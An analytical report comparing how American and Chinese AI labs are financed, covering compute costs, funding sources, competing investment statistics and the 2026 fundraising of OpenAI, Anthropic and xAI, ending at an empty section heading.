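# How Chinese and American AI Labs Are Financed, and Why Chinese State Money Has Favoured Chips

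## What do AI labs need money for, and where can it come from?

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Almost all of them are American or Chinese. The American labs include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), and units of Google and Meta. The Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, and units of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by months, yet the American labs have much more money behind them. The Chinese state invests in many industries it considers strategic, but it has put far more into semiconductors than into the companies that train models. Part of the explanation is what a lab has to buy before any customer pays it, and what each funder expects in return.

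### What a lab pays for

AI labs spend most of their money on compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

An AI lab needs money for more than the final training run, the computation that produces the model it releases. It must first run smaller-scale experiments to work out what to train, and it also generates synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and trains models that it never releases. Press accounts often leave out this research compute and quote the cost of the final run as the cost of the model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training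 compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. They found that final runs were also a minority of the spending at MiniMax and Zhipu, whose accounts became public when the two companies listed their shares. The exact proportions are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of each run from assumptions about chip prices and how fully the chips were used.

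Serving users, which engineers call inference, is the other large use of compute, and its cost grows with every question a customer asks. The research group Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch based these figures on press reports of the company's projections and describes them as somewhat speculative. A lab can also leave the cost of inference to its customers. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) explains that Zhipu earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on clients' own machines, so the clients paid for the chips.

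Staff costs include shares as well as salaries. Shares given to employees count as an expense although no cash leaves the company, which is one reason a lab's reported loss can exceed the cash it has used up. Data costs include licences for text and images and wages for people who write and grade examples. When a model generates the data, the cost is counted under compute instead.

An AI lab pays for research, data, the final training run and most of its payroll before a new model earns anything. Only the cost of serving the model comes when customers start using it. This gap between spending and income is severe for a young lab. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan ($27 million) and spent 1.595 billion yuan (about $225 million at the same rate) on research and development, roughly 72% of it on compute.

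Even serving models to customers takes some money in advance, because a lab has to reserve chips before it knows how much demand there will be. Reserving late is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year ones. The company named this and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation program as main reasons for its $567 million operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Suppliers sign long contracts with customers they expect to be able to pay, so a lab with rich backers may also get more computing for each dollar.

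### Who supplies the money, and for what

Investors can buy shares in a lab, which is equity financing, or lend to it. Shareholders own part of the company and gain or lose with it, but they have no right to their money back. Lenders are owed interest and repayment whether or not the lab prospers, so they care much more about whether it will have steady income.

**Founders' money** is the simplest kind. DeepSeek started with profits from its founder's hedge fund. A founder who funds a lab wants control over what it works on, and answers to nobody else about when it should make a profit. The founder's fortune limits how much money the lab can get this way. Some founders keep control after outsiders invest by giving themselves special shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes a single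 share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A company of the co-founders holds that share.

**Venture capital** funds collect money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families and buy shares in young private companies. They expect most of these investments to fail, so they look for companies that could grow fast enough to make up for the losses. A fund has to return its own investors' money within several years, which it does by selling its shares, either to another company or on a stock exchange. Venture capital is hard to raise where these sales, known as exits, are difficult.

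**Corporate investors** usually want business as well as a return. A cloud company that invests in a lab gains a large customer for its data centers and early access to good models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the American competition regulator the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet with OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies obtained shares, a part of the labs' revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The deals also required the labs to spend large sums on the investors' own cloud services, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, so some of the investment returns to the investor as cloud fees. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, investors,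 customers and competitors, and might put their own need for chips first.

**A share listing**, or initial public offering, lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares in the company. Public shareholders want regular financial reports and the freedom to sell on any trading day. A listing can raise more money than private investors would supply, but some of it may go to existing shareholders rather than the company. When Anthropic (2026) priced its offering at $83 a share in November, it was selling about 956 million shares itself, and existing holders were selling another 24 million. The holders received the proceeds from their own shares, which were worth almost $2 billion.

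**Banks** want interest, repayment on schedule, and collateral. Labs make poor borrowers by these standards because many lose money, and those that rent their chips own little that a bank could seize and sell. A lab may still arrange a credit line as a reserve. Converge Digest reported that OpenAI had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion when it closed a funding round in 2026.

**Bonds** are loans divided into pieces that investors can buy and resell. Buyers accept a fixed return, so they need to believe that the borrower will still be paying years from now. This suits data centers better than experiments. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) points out that debt lets a company spread the cost of a building over its long life. It also describes the growth of private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to a company on terms negotiated for the particular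 project. The large borrowers are mostly hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers. Some of their borrowing sits in separate legal vehicles outside their balance sheets, so published debt figures can be too low. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "shadow borrowing". Bonds have played little part in financing Chinese AI so far. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) found AI firms there relying on equity and bank loans.

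**Sovereign wealth funds** invest a country's savings, often from oil or trade surpluses. They can wait longer for returns than venture funds can, and some hope their investments will also bring data centers or expertise to their country. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, helped lead the same OpenAI round alongside venture firms and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank.

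**State funds** with an industrial purpose may accept a low return in exchange for something the government wants, such as factories in a poor province or a domestic source of a part that a foreign government could withhold. China does much of this investing through guidance funds, which put government money into priority industries, usually through lower-level funds and alongside private investors.

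**Revenue** is the only source of money that brings neither new owners nor new creditors. Labs charge monthly subscriptions, fees for each use, or licence fees for models that customers run themselves. Customers can leave if the product doesn't work or they don't like the price.

Because sales change quickly, labs often report annual recurring revenue (ARR), a recent month's subscription and usage revenue multiplied by twelve. A lab that sold $1 billion in October has an ARR of $12 billion, even if it sold only $6 billion in the whole year. The exact formula varies. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes. Labs also record sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for a lab's model through a cloud company and the cloud company keeps $20, one lab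 may record $100 and another $80. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic used the first method and OpenAI used the second for some of its partner sales. Neither method is improper, but a ranking that mixes them is misleading.

### Independent labs and labs inside large companies

All of these sources matter to an independent lab. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are independent in the sense that each is a separate company and must sell shares or borrow if it spends more than it earns.

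Google, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu run their AI labs as part of a larger business. The labs get their budgets from the parent company rather than from funding rounds. The parent pays with revenue from advertising, online shopping, games or cloud services, or with borrowed money. Counts of investment deals therefore leave out Google DeepMind, even though it is one of the best-equipped labs in the world. The parents also don't usually publish what their labs cost.

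Analysts therefore look at two figures for the parent as a whole. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting assets, in this case mostly chips, servers and data centers. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations, minus capex. A company with plenty of free cash flow can expand its lab without outside funding, while one whose free cash flow has turned negative must use savings, borrow or sell shares. Capex can miss some AI spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent paid about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in advance for AI-related purchases. According to Rhodium Group, this appeared under operating cash flow, outside the quarter's capex of 59 billion yuan ($8.8 billion). The prepayments reduced free cash flow, but capex alone would have left out nearly half of the combined total of prepayments and capex.

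One way around the problem is to measure computing power instead of money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power used by each of five large developers, whether the developer owns the chips, rents them or gets them from its parent. Google DeepMind and Anthropic can be compared on that measure.

### Reading a funding figure

Most errors in comparisons of AI funding come from three confusions, which an invented lab, Lantern, can illustrate. Lantern announces a $10 billion funding round at a valuation of $100 billion. Its investors pay $4 billion at signing and promise the other $6 billion if Lantern reaches a sales target. Lantern then pays $3 billion to rent chips from a cloud company, Cumulus. In the same year, Cumulus spends $8 billion on data centers that Lantern shares with dozens of other customers.

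Headlines will report that Lantern has raised $10 billion, but it has received only $4 billion. If sales disappoint, the rest may never come. The gap between money committed and money paid in can last for years, and databases differ on when they count committed money. Labs also make commitments to their suppliers. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion in its November 2026 filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some running for up to two decades. It had raised about $141 billion from investors, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and still had about $131 billion on hand.

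The $100 billion valuation is the price new investors paid for one share multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that founders and employees already held. Nobody has paid that amount, and the full $10 billion would buy a tenth of the company. If the next investors pay half as much per share, the valuation halves without changing Lantern's bank balance. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May 2026 round, at a valuation of $965 billion. A rising valuation can even produce a loss on paper. Anthropic reported a net loss of almost $81 billion for the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of only $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to notes whose recorded value had to rise as the company's shares became more valuable.

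Finally, the $8 billion of capex belongs to Cumulus. Adding it to Lantern's $4 billion would treat buildings that Lantern shares with many others as Lantern's own, and would count the $3 billion of rent twice if Cumulus used the rent to help pay for them. This mistake is easy to make with national totals, because "AI investment" may mean shares in labs, data centers or both. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, so industry capex is a poor guide to what the labs can spend.

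The division of costs between AI labs and the cloud companies they rent from changes over time. In 2024 OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute and relied on the cloud, according to Epoch AI. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had begun to arrange its own data centers, with partners providing the sites and power, and had taken on lease payments of about $125 billion over five years. Costs that once appeared only in a cloud company's capital expenditure now appear among a lab's own obligations, so a comparison between two years can show a change for that reason alone.

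## How large is the gap in private AI investment, and how reliable are the figures?

The most widely quoted figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. China still ranked second in the world, ahead of the United Kingdom at $5.9 billion.

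The gap has only recently become this wide. Private AI investment grew by 160% in the US and 32% in China during 2025, which implies 2024 totals of about $110 billion and $9.4 billion, a ratio of 12. Over the whole period from 2013 to 2025, the ratio was below 6. The gap widened partly because investment in China fell. Chinese AI venture deals dropped from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023 and had recovered only to $10.5 billion by 2025, according to PitchBook, which sells data on private deals (Tng and George, 2026, *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*).

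### Other counts

The OECD (2026), which counts only venture capital, put AI investment in 2025 at $194 billion in the US and $13.9 billion in China, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The American venture industry's trade association, NVCA (2026), counted $320 billion of US venture investment in all industries that year, and put AI's share at 65%, or about $208 billion. Dividing that by PitchBook's figure of $10.5 billion for China gives a ratio of about 20 to 1. Fortune (2026), using data from PitchBook and NVCA, reported a different US total for all industries that year, $339.4 billion.

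The Chinese totals are small enough that a single entry can change them noticeably. PitchBook's list of the largest Chinese AI deals includes $1.5 billion for Avatr, an electric car maker, which is equal to 14% of PitchBook's Chinese AI total for 2024. The list also includes a $700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025, although Fortune described the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in 2026 as its first external funding. If Fortune is right, PitchBook's Chinese total for 2025 is about 7% too high.

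Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimates that American AI companies raised more than $380 billion of venture funding between 2023 and 2026, and Chinese start-ups barely a tenth of that, according to Yap (2026) in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*. Yap runs the Asian business of a financing firm and argues that Chinese founders need new kinds of finance. PitchBook's Chinese figures from 2023 to 12 April 2026 add up to $38.4 billion, almost exactly a tenth of $380 billion.

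BCG's American total looks low, however. The OECD's figure of $194 billion for 2025 and the roughly $172 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI raised in the first quarter of 2026 add up to about $366 billion. That would leave only about $14 billion of BCG's total for 2023, 2024 and every other American company in early 2026. BCG probably stopped counting before the 2026 rounds. If it stopped at the end of 2025, the matching PitchBook total for China is $29.3 billion, and the American total is 13 times as large.

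For the first quarter of 2026 there are at least four Chinese figures:

- $9.1 billion for AI venture deals, in PitchBook's data to 12 April.
- More than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) for AI start-ups, according to Lee (2026), in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.
- $20 billion for venture investment in all industries, which Yap compares with $267 billion in the US.
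- 234.4 billion yuan (about $34 billion) for all private-market deals, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today.

The second and third figures can't both come from the same dataset. Together they would mean that AI received four-fifths of Chinese venture capital, but PitchBook put AI's share at 38%.

| Source | What it counts | Period | US ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
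| Stanford HAI | Private investment in AI companies | 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| NVCA; Tng and George | AI venture capital | 2025 | about 208 | 10.5 | 20 |
| OECD | AI venture capital | 2025 | 194 | 13.9 | 14 |
| BCG, cited by Yap | AI venture capital | 2023 to 2026 | over 380 | "barely a tenth" | about 10 |
| Yap | Venture capital, all industries | First quarter of 2026 | 267 | 20 | 13 |
| Stanford HAI | Private investment in AI companies | 2013 to 2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 6 |

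### How Stanford's figure is built

Stanford HAI gets its investment data from Quid, an analytics company. Quid combines two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase, and searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". It keeps companies that have received more than $1.5 million over roughly the past decade and adds up their private funding.

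Whether a company qualifies therefore depends on how it describes itself, so a drug developer that uses machine learning can be counted in the same total as OpenAI. Worldwide, the category that includes model developers, AI infrastructure, research and governance received $143.2 billion in 2025, or 42% of the total. The ratio of 23 therefore compares two national start-up markets, and frontier labs are only part of each.

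Stanford HAI has a separate series for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. This series should reflect the labs' funding more closely, and it shows $163.6 billion for the US against $1.5 billion for China, a ratio of about 110. But it relies on a search for the phrase "generative AI" or close variants, so it could miss a Chinese developer that describes its product as a "large model". Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that it may misclassify some firms. The OECD found only $35.3 billion of venture capital for generative AI worldwide in 2025, while Stanford HAI found $170.9 billion of private investment. The ratio of 110 is not a reliable measure of the gap when estimates of the total differ this much.

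The main series leaves out several kinds of money, and the omissions don't all favour the same country.

The private investment figures exclude what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own AI labs. The American lead in internal spending is proportionally smaller than in private investment. Lee cites an estimate that large American technology companies will spend about 6.7 times as much on capital expenditure in 2026 as their Chinese counterparts.

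Stanford HAI counts public offerings separately from private investment. This will matter more in the 2026 figures, because leaving out listings will understate the American total far more than the Chinese one. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised about $0.6 billion when they listed in January, while Anthropic itself offered shares worth about $79 billion in November.

**Undisclosed and small deals.** The parties kept the amount secret in 324 of the 5,505 deals in 2025, so Quid has no figure for them. A rival series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology fills such gaps with estimates from comparable deals. About 40% of its deal amounts are usually undisclosed, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). If Chinese companies are more secretive than American ones, Quid's ratio is too high, but neither source shows whether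 they are. The $1.5 million threshold excludes many tiny companies but probably little money.

Stanford's total may include some lending, because Quid's definition of a private placement covers newly issued "equity or debt". The Georgetown series counts only equity. Including debt probably raises the American figure more than the Chinese one, because Chinese AI firms borrow mainly from banks, and an ordinary bank loan is not a private placement.

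Stanford HAI warns that its private investment figures don't account for government-backed funding in countries like China. Yet the figures don't fully exclude state money. The appendix to its AI Index lists stakes held by governments among Quid's investment data, and Chinese private funds raise much of their money from the state. State-backed investors supplied 20% of the money in yuan venture funds in 2014 and 41% in 2023, according to a partner at the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital quoted by KrASIA. The American figure also omits public money, but much less of it. Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

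### The $184 billion of state investment

Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023 to show how much the private figures might miss. In *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), the newsletter China Innovation Watch concluded from this estimate that the two countries are "considerably closer" than private funding suggests. But the estimate ends in 2023, so it can't support that conclusion for 2025.

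*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identifies 1,863 government venture funds and follows their money through Chinese shareholder records. Most of the money goes into other funds first, and some of those invest in further funds, so the paper traces up to four layers of ownership. This links more than 90% of the money to companies that make goods or services. The government funds came to $912 billion across all industries, though the paper calls this sum investment in one place and the funds' total capital in another.

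Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in about 80 million Chinese company registrations. Their keywords included machine learning and computer vision, but also big data, robotics and automation, so a maker of factory equipment could qualify. The search produced 1.4 million "AI firms", of which 9,623 had received money from government funds. That money totalled $184 billion, an average of $19 million per firm.

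This definition is much looser than Quid's, and it covers little of the money that frontier labs raise. The data end in 2023, and all the large rounds for model developers on PitchBook's list came in 2024 or later.

The $184 billion also accumulated over 24 years, so it should not be added directly to one year of private investment. Spread evenly, it comes to $7.7 billion a year, and adding that to China's $12.4 billion for 2025 would lower Stanford's ratio from 23 to 14. Government investment in AI has grown since 2015, so an even spread gives too low a figure for recent years. If the whole sum had been invested in the last ten of the 24 years, it would average $18.4 billion a year and the ratio would be 9. Neither ratio is an estimate for 2025, because the number of new government funds has fallen since 2019 and the study does not show what the funds invested after 2023.

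Both calculations also count some money twice. Private funds had also invested in 4,115 of the 9,623 firms, and those firms made up 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio. When a government fund invests in a private fund that then backs a start-up, the same money can appear in both totals.

The $184 billion in guidance fund money is more useful when compared with private investment over the same years. Subtracting 2024 and 2025 from Stanford's long-run totals leaves about $361 billion for the US and $110 billion for China from 2013 to 2023. Adding all the guidance fund money would raise China's total to about $294 billion, four-fifths of the American figure, though the guidance fund data uses a looser definition and includes double counting. State money may therefore have kept funding for Chinese AI companies as a whole fairly close to that of American ones until 2023. In 2024 and 2025,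 American companies raised another $396 billion privately, while Chinese companies raised $22 billion.

### What a few very large rounds do to the ratio

Much of that American money went to a handful of companies. By the third quarter of 2025, the ten largest deals made up 38.9% of all US venture investment for the year, according to PitchBook (2025). Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Rebound in Past Year Driven by AI and Mega-Rounds* (2026) lists the year's largest fundraisers, using CB Insights data. OpenAI came first with $41 billion and Anthropic second with $32.5 billion. Scale took in $14.8 billion and xAI $12.8 billion, while Databricks and Aligned each raised $5 billion. These six companies, all American, raised about $111 billion in total.

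Subtracting these sums from the national totals gives a rough idea of the rest of the market:

| 2025 ratio, US to China | All deals | Without OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Without all six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| OECD | 14 | 8 | 6 |

These ratios combine figures from different databases, which give different amounts for the funding rounds that the calculation removes. CB Insights reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Databricks raised $91 billion in 2025, but NVCA reports nearly $60 billion for the same four companies plus CoreWeave, a cloud company. One possible reason is that investors promised some of the money in 2025 and paid it later. If the OECD also recorded smaller amounts than CB Insights, the calculation in the table subtracts too much and the ratio of 6 is too low.

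Removing large deals from only one country also seems unfair. PitchBook's list has two Chinese deals from 2025, the disputed DeepSeek round and a $720 million deal for the chip designer Moore Threads. Without them, the ratios in the last column rise to 16 and 7. China has had no cluster of giant rounds comparable to the American one.

Investment became even more concentrated in early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised 67.3% of the $255.5 billion in AI venture deals that PitchBook counted worldwide in the first quarter. Subtracting their share and the $9.1 billion that went to Chinese companies leaves $74 billion for all other AI companies, so American companies outside the top three raised at most eight times as much as Chinese ones. Including the three labs, American companies raised between 19 and 27 times as much.

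The large rounds distort a comparison of ordinary AI start-ups, such as a medical software company in Boston and one in Hangzhou, so it makes sense to exclude them there. But they make up most of the investment in frontier labs, and a ratio that excludes them leaves out the most important companies.

### A defensible range

In 2025, American AI companies raised about 14 to 23 times as much private money as Chinese ones, or about 6 to 16 times as much without the six largest American fundraisers. The low figures come from the OECD's venture capital data and the high figures from Stanford's broader count. I would not narrow either range further, because the sources count different companies and deals.

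Both ranges cover one year of outside investment in privately held companies classed as AI companies, whatever they make. They include only some Chinese state money, and they exclude share listings and the budgets of labs inside large technology companies. A ratio of 23 therefore doesn't mean that an American frontier lab has 23 times as much to spend as a Chinese one.

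## How do American frontier labs raise their money?

OpenAI and Anthropic now need more money than ordinary venture capital can provide. Amazon, SoftBank and the chip designer Nvidia agreed to supply $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026. Anthropic raised almost as much in November by selling shares to the public and to its own suppliers. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which listed its shares in June.

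| Lab | Date | Type of sale | Amount ($bn) | Valuation ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | Private round | 6.6 | 157 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Private round | 40 | 300 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Private round | 122 | 852 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Private round | 65 | 965 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Public offering and sale to suppliers | 117.6 | about 1,500 |

The amounts for OpenAI are what investors agreed to pay. The last one for Anthropic is what the company received, before fees.

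### OpenAI

OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold in 18 months, going by the figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026), SoftBank co-led the latest round with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Abu Dhabi's MGX, and the investment companies TPG, T. Rowe Price and D.E. Shaw Ventures. Most of SoftBank's co-leaders must have contributed much less than Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) or SoftBank ($30 billion).

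OpenAI could not count on all of this money at once. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) explains that OpenAI gets $35 billion of Amazon's share only if it goes public or reaches a technological milestone. This condition does not apply to the other $87 billion. By November OpenAI had put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so Amazon's $35 billion will not arrive before then unless OpenAI reaches the milestone first. Meanwhile, OpenAI was raising another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, nearly 50% above its March valuation.

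### Anthropic

Anthropic raised $32.5 billion in 2025 and much more in 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares under an agreement signed in March, Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April, and a $65 billion round followed in May.

Anthropic's public offering was the largest ever. On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed, giving it a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

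The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026). Early reports put the proceeds at only $81.3 billion because they did not include another 147 million shares, which the banks that ran the sale had an option to buy and bought in full. At the same price, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies: Google, Microsoft, the chip designers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures chips for many of the others. The company therefore received about $117.6 billion in all, compared with the roughly $141 billion it had raised in its whole history up to October.

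The seven companies' shares carry no votes. Anthropic issues this class mainly to what its registration statement calls "strategic business partners", so suppliers can own a large part of the company without voting for its directors. Separate agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its cap.

### xAI

SpaceX's offering in June raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Only part of this will fund AI, because SpaceX also has to pay for rockets and satellites. The latest clear evidence of xAI's own fundraising is PitchBook's figures for the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion. If PitchBook counted OpenAI's round in full, Anthropic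 and xAI raised about $50 billion between them.

SpaceX also earns money from Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by some time in 2029 on computing power from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary. It expected to pay $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was ready in December 2026. Either company can end the contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run out in January and March 2027, so SpaceX can't rely on the full amount. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the contracts' yearly value at 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

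### Sovereign wealth funds

Gulf money has gone into these labs, but the amounts are hard to establish. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied all but $12 billion of OpenAI's March round, and the rest came from MGX, the other co-leaders, Microsoft and many smaller investors. MGX therefore supplied less than a tenth of the round, and probably far less.

There seems to be no published total for what Gulf or Singaporean state funds have invested in the three labs. These funds may also have bought shares in the two public offerings. All seven buyers in Anthropic's private sale were companies. On this evidence, technology companies have supplied much more money than foreign governments, at least in the biggest rounds of 2026.

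### Revenue and losses

OpenAI needs investors' money to pay its current bills. Anthropic mostly doesn't.

| 2026, $bn | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | about 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Revenue, third quarter | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating result, second quarter | −10.1 | about +2.2 |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | −10.9 | about +2.5 |

The adjusted results leave out the cost of paying employees in shares, and Anthropic's also leave out its donation program, so both companies look better than they would in ordinary accounts. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界, which would bring its loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's unadjusted operating loss was $567 million.

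OpenAI's loss grew more slowly than its revenue. It lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Its revenue from businesses doubled over the same period and now makes up more than half of the total. Still, revenue covered less than half of its adjusted costs. At the third-quarter rate, the $87 billion that came without Amazon's condition would cover two years of adjusted losses. This is only a rough guide to how long the money will last, because some costs use no cash in the quarter they appear in the accounts, and some payments appear as costs later.

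By Rijo's figures, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million. The net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion and, as in the first half of the year, most of it came from the rising value of the company's notes. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion.

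Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes partly from counting sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI in some cases counts only its own share. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the cloud companies kept a fifth of such sales, a figure chosen only for illustration, counting only Anthropic's share would put its third-quarter revenue at about $15.3 billion, still one and a half times OpenAI's. Its operating loss would not change, because revenue and costs would both fall by the cloud companies' share.

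The same difference explains why OpenAI gave its annualized revenue as about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Sales had not collapsed, though Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, describes the gap as a shortfall. OpenAI's figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion.

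Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the offering. It needs $118 billion more because it has promised to buy so much computing power. It roughly breaks even, so it doesn't need the money for its running costs.

### How a supplier's investment works

Amazon's agreements with Anthropic are among the best documented examples, because Anthropic had to describe them in its filing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms.

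Amazon paid about $5 billion for new shares in Anthropic and has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion. Each step becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must generally pay the difference if it uses less computing power than planned. It pays as Amazon delivers the capacity, and Amazon records the payments as revenue.

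Amazon gains from its shares in Anthropic as well as from the sales. It has invested $18 billion in the company and valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than 13 times as much. Much of that value is in old interest-free loans that convert into shares. Amazon valued the $6.2 billion still outstanding at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same loans at $130.5 billion on the same day. The two companies use different methods, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for the size of the difference. The offering price of $83 a share implied a higher value than either.

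Google's terms are similar, but some of its money depends on Anthropic's sales. Google paid $10 billion for shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030 if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. With Amazon's minimum, the total is $276.2 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver.

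An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom without paying any cash at the start. Instead of paying the rent, it can issue notes to Broadcom, up to a total of $42 billion. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. A rent bill of $1 billion would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year. Broadcom carries the risk that Anthropic, which can use the chips now, can't pay later.

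OpenAI has published much less about its contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally that includes some upper limits as well as firm orders, puts them at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of this is with the software and cloud company Oracle, and $250 billion is with Microsoft. The tally gives Amazon $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

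### Is the money going in circles?

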